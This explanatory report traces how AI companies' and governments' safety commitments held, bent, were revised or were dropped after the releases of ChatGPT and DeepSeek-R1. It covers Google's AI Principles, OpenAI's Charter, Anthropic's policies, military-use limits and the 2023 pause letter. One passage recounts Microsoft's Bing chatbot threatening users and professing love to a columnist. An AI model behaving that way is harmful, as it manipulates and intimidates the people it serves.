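# What happened to AI safety commitments after ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

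## What were the two shocks, and what counts as keeping a commitment?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies and governments about how they will build, test, release or regulate artificial intelligence. Most are voluntary, meaning that no law enforces them. OpenAI and Google published broad principles in 2018, and the promises grew more specific over the next six years. By 2024, leading developers were pledging to test each frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) for severe risks and to withhold it if those risks were too high.

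Two releases changed the conditions under which companies had to keep such promises. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released the model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. Each was a shock, which here means a rival's release that makes competitors and governments sharply revise their beliefs about how close the race is. In both cases, the technology existed before the release caused alarm.

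### ChatGPT

ChatGPT answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary conversation. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free "research preview" to gather users' feedback. OpenAI built it on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, and made it conversational through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. It then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The company had already used almost the same method on an earlier model, InstructGPT.

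OpenAI was fairly open about ChatGPT's faults. Its launch post warned of plausible but false answers and said the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. OpenAI also presented the launch that set off the race as part of its safety practice, calling it a step in "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive systems to the public and using the lessons from each to improve the next one's safeguards.

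The chatbot had a million users within about five days, according to Fortune (2023). *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. TikTok took about nine months to reach the same number, and Instagram took two and a half years, according to the think tank ITIF (2023). UBS based its estimate on an analytics firm's data, not a count by OpenAI, but even if the estimate were double the true number, ChatGPT would have grown about twice as fast as TikTok. Any company with a comparable model in its laboratory could now see what it might lose by waiting to release it.

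### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model from December 2024. The central technique was to give R1 problems in mathematics, coding and logic, check the final answers by fixed rules, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI had shown how powerful this approach was some months earlier with its own reasoning model, o1.

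R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored close to each other on the tests in DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and o1 solved 79.2%. In competitive programming, R1's rating was 2029 and o1's was 2061. o1 led by more on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and on a test of short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because it could not easily access the model from mainland China, so the comparison is not controlled. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the competing American AI company Anthropic, also judged the results similar.

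Unlike OpenAI with o1, DeepSeek published R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and build on them. It did not release the training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) classes the model as "open weights" rather than truly open source. Open weights matter for safety promises because a developer cannot recall them. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that others could weaken the model's safety protections by training it further.

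People argued about R1's cost, but the figure of roughly $6 million that circulated in January 2025 was for V3, its base model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek gave no official figure for R1 until September 2025, when, CTV News reported, it put the cost at $294,000 in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. That figure covers only the additional training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model.

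Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, took the $6 million at face value and attacked the comparison people were drawing from it. His points were these:

- The $6 million paid for one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and not billions.
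- By his estimate the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also, he thought, about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the same curve. A cost one-eighth that of year-old American models would therefore have been normal.

Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders cannot check his figure for Claude, and the fourfold rate is his guess. But DeepSeek had drawn the same distinction between one run and a research programme in its own report. His account also undercuts the claim, repeated in *Brief analysis*, that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. If "a few" tens of millions means thirty to fifty million dollars, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between five and nine times as much to train as V3.

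On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, investors sold technology shares around the world. DeepSeek's free assistant had by then overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by just under 17%, and the company lost $592.7 billion in market value, which Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters reported as a record one-day loss for a Wall Street stock. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives a slightly lower figure.) The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" because he thought the release was clearly not bad for the company. He also thought the real innovation was V3, which had been public for a month.

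### Why a rival's advance strains a promise

Suppose a company has promised three months of safety tests before every release. With a twelve-month lead over its nearest rival, it can keep the promise and still come out nine months ahead. If it then learns that its lead is only two months, the same tests would leave it a month behind, even though the danger they exist to catch hasn't changed.

A company deciding whether to keep a commitment also considers what other developers are likely to do. Much of the harm that safety commitments address could come from anybody's model, so one developer's restraint only partly protects the public unless the others hold back as well. A strong new competitor that has promised nothing makes general restraint look less likely. The company then gives up more by keeping its promise and expects the promise to achieve less, though it may be relying on bad information.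 If Amodei was right that V3 sat on an ordinary trend of falling costs, the release should have barely changed anyone's estimate of the race. Many people nevertheless changed their estimates in one day, and a company under pressure acts on its current estimate even if that estimate is wrong.

In his essay, Amodei treated a rival's advance as a reason to press on. Companies in democracies, he wrote, "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail." He did not conclude that safety mattered less. The following month, he criticised the Paris AI Summit as "a missed opportunity" for international discussion of the subject, according to Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit*. A company can want both to win and to have common rules, which would make its own restraint less of a competitive disadvantage.

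A shock can also lead to new commitments, because alarm gives governments a reason to ask for them and companies a reason to offer them. Most of the commitments that people now argue about date from the two years after ChatGPT, a period that opened with a public letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest models. There is therefore no reason to assume that both releases pushed commitments in the same direction. A change that followed a release was also not necessarily caused by it. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, which makes political reactions to the model hard to separate from the change of government.

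### Who can enforce a commitment

How much strain a promise can bear depends partly on who is able to insist on it.

Company principles and safety frameworks depend on the company's willingness to keep them. A safety framework is a published policy on how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. It may contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not in place. It may also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. Boards, employees, customers and journalists can press a company to comply, but the company can rewrite the document at any time.

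Promises to a government give an outside party some leverage. After companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, officials could ask about those commitments and consider them when awarding contracts or drafting rules, but could not enforce them in court as contracts. The leverage also depends on who holds office, since a new administration may take no interest in promises made to the last one. The commitments companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024 also belong in this category, because companies made the promises, even though governments hosted the meeting.

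Declarations between governments carry only diplomatic weight, and they often contain few commitments specific enough to break. At the first AI summit, in England in 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration acknowledging the risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries backed a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. Tech Brew describes the Paris pledge as non-binding.

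Law is the exception, because regulators can investigate and courts can impose penalties. A company under competitive pressure cannot amend a statute by itself, but it can lobby, and legislators can delay or soften laws they have passed. That process is slower and more public than a company changing its own commitments.

### Held, bent, revised or dropped

A commitment has held if it is still in force and, as far as the public record shows, those who made it have followed it. It has bent if it is still in force but they followed it late, in part or only under a generous reading. It was revised if they changed its text, openly or without notice, and dropped if they withdrew it or no longer claim it.

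A hypothetical company, Tern, promises to publish a system card (also called a model card) on the day it releases any new frontier model. In this document, a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Tern releases a model on 1 June.

The promise has held if the card appears on 1 June and bent if it appears on 22 June. It has also bent if Tern labels the release a "preview" and argues that previews do not count, while millions of people use the model. If Tern changes "on the day" to "within a reasonable time" in May and publishes the card in August, the promise is revised. Tern can then truthfully claim to be complying with its policy, so the comparison has to start from the original wording. The promise is dropped if Tern deletes it, or leaves the old page online while its spokesman says the policy no longer applies.

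Some cases are hard to classify. A revision can make a promise stricter. If a new edition of a framework leaves out one promise and keeps the others, the company has revised the framework and dropped that promise. Conditional promises are harder still. A company that promises to pause at a certain threshold, and never reaches it, has kept its promise without ever having to pause.

Outsiders can see whether and when Tern published a system card, and whether the wording of its policy changed, since old copies of web pages survive. They mostly cannot see whether the tests behind the card were thorough, or whether managers overruled the people who ran them. Outsiders were similarly limited in what they could check in the argument over DeepSeek's costs. Amodei observed that they can verify the size of an open model but not how much text its makers trained it on. OpenAI likewise claimed "substantial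 reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" in its launch post for ChatGPT without giving figures.

Judgments about promises to publish can therefore be fairly firm, but judgments about promises to test well, secure a model or hold it back depend on leaks, former employees, outside evaluators and the companies' own accounts. Silence does not prove that a company broke one of these promises, since it may have done the work without reporting it.

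### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI Principles.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes the pause letter.
- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
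- November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration in England.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1; Trump takes office.
- 27 January 2025: Technology shares fall.
- February 2025: Google revises its AI Principles; governments meet at the Paris AI Action Summit.
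- April 2025: OpenAI revises its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on frontier AI.
- February 2026: Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- September 2026: Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord on AI, as the Associated Press reported that month.

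## What happened to the pledges made before ChatGPT?

By November 2022, the leading AI companies had made few safety promises that outsiders could check. Google had published a list of principles, and OpenAI its Charter. Anthropic had held back a finished model, but no published rule required it to. Much of the companies' caution in those years was habit, which they could drop without breaking a promise.

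### Google and Microsoft speed up

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in a restricted demo app. Google had promised in its 2018 AI Principles to design its systems to be "appropriately cautious", but it set no rule about how much to test a chatbot or when to release one.

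CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees at a staff meeting in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company was moving more conservatively. Google also had a commercial reason to wait. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was due to caution.

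Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and moved teams onto new AI products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not issued a code red himself. In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews. This is unusually direct evidence that a shock lowered a company's safety standard, although it comes from a leaked plan rather than a public statement.

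Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Its promotional material contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch. On either account, Google launched Bard after reviewers had objected. Its practice had plainly changed, although its promise to be "appropriately cautious" was too vague for anyone to prove that Google had broken it.

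ChatGPT was an opportunity for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. On 7 February 2023 it launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on a newer OpenAI model. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot threatened them or, in one with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, said it loved him. Microsoft had found the fault by letting the public use the product. It said that long conversations confused the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day.

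In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it was investing more in the field overall. Most of the team was gone before ChatGPT came out. It had about 30 members in 2020, and Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft was already hurrying by then. According to Platformer, a vice-president told the team in a meeting that October that senior executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands at very high speed. The final cut was also part of a company-wide round of 10,000 redundancies.

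### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

Anthropic had given up more than Google or Microsoft for the sake of caution. It disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

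Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, and her co-authors at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, cited Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of a costly signal, a statement or action that hurts the sender if it backs down. They contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. But the delay was a weaker signal about the future, because Anthropic had not said how long it would wait or what it would do next time, and so faced no obvious penalty when it stopped waiting. The restraint also did not prevent a race. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives feared that rivals would release chatbots first.

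Anthropic changed course after ChatGPT's release and cited rivals' progress as the reason, writing that it had begun deploying Claude "now that the gap between it and the public state of the ...". This reasoning went beyond the need to keep up. If the worry was that releasing Claude would show competitors what was possible, holding it back achieved less once ChatGPT had already shown them.

Many people believed that Anthropic had promised more than this. Several who had talked with Dario Amodei or his staff later recalled an understanding that the company would stay close to the frontier for research but release only "second-best" models. Their complaints grew loud in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests. The company's defenders answered that the critics were treating private conversations and one line in a blog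 post as a firm commitment.

The defenders are right about the published record. *Core views* states an aim to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, but it does not promise to release only models weaker than a rival's. It also warns against "excessive caution", on the ground that safety researchers who fall far behind the frontier cannot study the systems that matter. So many people remember the same private assurances that their accounts are some evidence that Anthropic's leaders encouraged the belief, but there is no agreed wording to compare with what the company did. Anthropic did abandon a practice in 2023, but outsiders cannot check the conversations that would show whether it also broke a promise.

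In the same essay, Anthropic said it would soon commit in writing to develop models past certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic gave up the policy's central promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

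### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

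For the clause to apply, three things have to be true:

- Another project is close to building AGI. OpenAI's example of a typical trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
- That project will get there before OpenAI does.
- The project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI defined neither term.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and appointed nobody outside the company to decide when the conditions were met. In practice, OpenAI itself would have to conclude, against its own commercial interest, that it was losing to a competitor it trusted.

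OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported that after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and that he declined. A merger might have had much the same effect as the clause. But the board's stated reason for dismissing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with it, not that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

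The case that the clause now applies became stronger in September 2026. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that at the briefing for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also described OpenAI's leaders openly invoking the arrival of AGI. If they were right, a close competitor such as Anthropic might well have had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. Anthropic also had a fair claim to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, because reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had given it the highest overall grade that July.

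There are good replies to this argument. Brockman was talking about OpenAI's own model, and the clause covers only another project that gets to AGI first. The same reviewers gave no company better than a C- for its handling of existential risks, so OpenAI could reasonably deny that any rival was safe enough to assist. It is also doubtful that Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI. Tech Trenches pointed out that the launch materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Still, OpenAI can hardly treat the first condition as remote when its president thinks AGI has arrived, and it has announced no agreement to assist anyone.

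Brockman added at the briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". He was referring to a clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. That clause never included the promise to assist a rival. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause's wording over the years, noted that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

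One day earlier, however, OpenAI had published a new statement of principles that omits the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which falls short of promising to stop competing and help a competitor. Altman also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain in the document why the earlier promise was missing. He argued in general terms that OpenAI had to be ready to update its positions as it learned more because the future was very unpredictable, and he did not name competition as a reason.

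Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded from the comparison that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be a good prediction, but OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the Charter there. In October 2025, it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its original non-profit. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". Either side can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco.

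Not For Private Gain, a campaign that pressed for stronger conditions on the reorganisation, counts the "stop-and-assist commitment" among the promises that survived it. That is a little generous, because a court could easily tell whether OpenAI had taken the Charter off its website but would find it much harder to decide that a rival was value-aligned and two years from AGI. The old structure also gave the Charter more weight. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* noted that the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier for-profit company put the Charter's principles above any duty to make a profit. The 2025 agreement has a narrower rule, which requires the new corporation's board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

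So the clause is still in force, and OpenAI has never acknowledged a situation that tested it. But OpenAI no longer gives it prominence. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by" Altman's five principles.

In November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on shared limits to how far AI may surpass people, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They argued that common rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and mentioned that OpenAI's own pause in training that September had come "at a real competitive cost". In 2018, OpenAI had said it would accept losing to a safe rival, whereas the 2026 proposal would limit all the competitors. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

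### Limits on military work

Google's limits on military work began with a staff protest in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help identify targets. Google did not renew the contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and that June it published its AI Principles with a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list covered weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology that breached human rights. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the company would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

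On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found the whole passage gone. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new wording could rule out some uses of AI in war, but it lets Google decide which ones.

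James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post. One reason they gave was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), in which they said democracies should lead. They also argued that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology (reproduced in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025). That is a sensible reason to update a seven-year-old document, but it does not explain removing the ban on weapons, since a company can sell a general-purpose product and still refuse particular uses of it.

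Google dropped its promise about weapons when it revised its AI principles. It announced the new principles publicly but did not draw attention to what it had deleted. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the blog post, which did not mention the old promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). The Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a letter to Google that the company had not drawn attention to the deletions.

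Google was already moving back toward military work before DeepSeek-R1 was released, though R1 may have made the competitive argument easier to put in writing. The company had been rebuilding its relationship with the Pentagon for years, and Markey's letter cites a *Wired* article on the subject from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Google acted fifteen days after R1's release, which suggests a link, but those were also the first fifteen days of Trump's presidency, and Pichai had attended the inauguration. Manyika and Hassabis published their post alongside Google's annual report on responsible AI, which the company had presumably been preparing for more than two weeks.

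Its main competitors had also moved first:

- On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, The Intercept reported. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. It did not cite competition.
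- In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, which allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. It presented the exceptions as a way to let governments benefit from its models.
- In November 2024, Meta let American defence agencies and their contractors use its open-weight Llama models, whose terms had forbidden military use. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, argued that American open models needed to succeed over Chinese ones. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for themselves.

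All three decisions came after ChatGPT and before R1. Only Meta gave competition as a central reason, and it meant competition between countries. ChatGPT probably influenced the decisions indirectly, by starting a boom that gave the companies products the Pentagon wanted to buy. By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

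A year later, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "gradually reversed course" between 2024 and 2026 on earlier bans on military applications. This describes the overall trend accurately but leaves out some differences between the companies. Google's original list had allowed a good deal of military work, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of their limits when they relaxed the rest.

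In February 2026, the Trump administration tested Anthropic's remaining limits when the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused. By its account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Voices Support For Rival Anthropic’s Position On Military AI Safeguards*, officials threatened to remove Claude from their systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry. Altman told his staff that OpenAI had similar "red lines" against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. On 28 February, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon "to fill the void", as Desmarais put it. The government did label Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

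Anthropic kept these limits when doing so was expensive, which is better evidence of commitment than the wording of any policy. But the limits are narrow, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. The refusal also did little to restrict the Pentagon's access to AI, because a competitor was ready to supply it. Some users did leave ChatGPT for Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal, and by April, according to Desmarais, Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's.

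## Why did no company pause after the 2023 open letter?

The best-known call for a halt in AI development came in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, from people outside the leading companies. None of those companies agreed to it, and since they had never promised to pause, they broke no commitment by continuing. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for days or weeks while still competing hard, so rivalry alone cannot explain why no company stopped in 2023.

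### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public a week later. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

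During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling existing products and doing most kinds of research. The signatories also asked policymakers for measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

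The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts. To support their case, they cited OpenAI's recent statement that leading developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree on limits to the growth of computing power. The letter responds, "We agree. That point is now."

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the letter on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the research institute he founded. Other signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was one of the few signatories who ran a company that trained large models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

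By August 2026 the letter's list of signatories had 31,810 names. Some early ones were fake, added by pranksters after people shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it had since checked the names at the top of the list.

### The following six months

Sam Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". In May he told a Senate committee that the company had no plans to start training it in the next six months. If that was true, OpenAI waited longer to start training its next major model than the signatories had asked. It announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

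This was still not the pause the letter's signatories wanted, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it and Altman did not offer it as part of an agreement with other companies. He also said at MIT that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues. OpenAI was probably following its existing schedule.

Google fairly clearly did what the signatories had asked laboratories not to do. On 10 May, six weeks after the letter was published, Sundar Pichai announced that Google was training a new model called Gemini. In December, Google said the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most common tests. Anthropic had similar plans. TechCrunch reported in April that the company had told investors it would build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. In the same pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in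 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released the open-weight Llama 2 a week later. Observers took these releases as signs that nobody was pausing, but neither company claimed to have surpassed GPT-4, so both models probably fell within the letter's limit.

Musk's conduct attracted more suspicion. He registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, before the letter was published, and announced it in July, less than four months after signing. He stood to gain from a pause, because xAI could have caught up while OpenAI waited. He was not necessarily violating the pause he had called for, since a new laboratory could have trained models for some time without reaching GPT-4's level.

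### Why the companies carried on

Musk's position was an extreme case of a general problem with the limit. GPT-4 was the strongest model available in March 2023, so a rule against training anything stronger would have stopped OpenAI at once and let everyone else continue until they matched GPT-4. OpenAI would have given up its lead, and Google would have had to stop just as it was preparing to overtake, so each could reasonably want the other to sign first.

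The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote in its FAQs that companies might privately welcome a pause but feel pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. A commitment already in place probably would, but that leaves the problem of getting one, since every company would still prefer to join last.

Critics also argued that a pause would help China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said so within weeks. The organisers answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. They have the better case on how long catching up would take. DeepSeek released R1 about 22 months after the letter, and even then Amodei judged its base model to be behind the best American ones. The companies could not have known this in 2023,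 but their closest competitors then were other American companies, and the organisers' answer about catching up did not apply to them.

Verification was another obstacle. The organisers proposed measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold that nobody would cross. But OpenAI had declined to disclose how much computation it had used for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Google therefore did not know exactly where the threshold lay and could not tell whether OpenAI had crossed it.

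Verifying a pause looks feasible in principle, because the largest training runs needed thousands of specialised chips in data centres that only a few companies could afford, and inspectors could have visited them. But no inspectorate existed, and the United States did not require developers to report very large training runs until October 2023. No leading company is known to have offered to pause and then withdrawn the offer because the others would not accept inspection. The lack of verification would have made an agreement fragile, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody tried to make one.

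The companies could have been brought together to discuss a pause, but no government wanted one. The institute had no authority over them and published a general appeal instead of an agreement for them to sign. The White House did have enough influence to convene them. On 4 May, it called in the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and in July it obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, but none of the commitments included a pause.

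The companies could also organise themselves when they saw a reason to. Those four founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three of them were using it to share information about Chinese competitors, which they suspected of training models on the outputs of American ones. They were cooperating in response to a rival's advance, but to protect their own lead.

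Many people doubted that six months would achieve much. Altman told the Senate committee he was not sure what companies would do when the six months ended. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign because he thought the technical problem might take decades to solve and wanted an indefinite halt instead.

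The organisers conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but said a pause would build political will for it. They pointed to the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA and then met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. That precedent shows that researchers can stop dangerous work voluntarily, but it is less encouraging about companies. Much of the biologists' money came from government agencies, which could make the new rules a condition of funding, while OpenAI and Google depended on investors and customers.

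Others objected to how the letter portrayed AI. Its first note cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, was among the critics who said that the letter fed hype and distracted from existing harms such as biased algorithms. The organisers replied that they also cared about present harms and had supported laws to address them. They answered the charge of hype by saying that they might be wrong about how soon AI would match human abilities, but that the consequences would be profound if they were right.

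This dispute divided researchers who might otherwise have jointly pressed companies to pause. It explains little about the companies' own decisions, because two months after the letter their leaders publicly endorsed a more alarming warning. The best explanation is that each company expected to fall behind its competitors if it stopped, and no government was willing to make them all stop at once.

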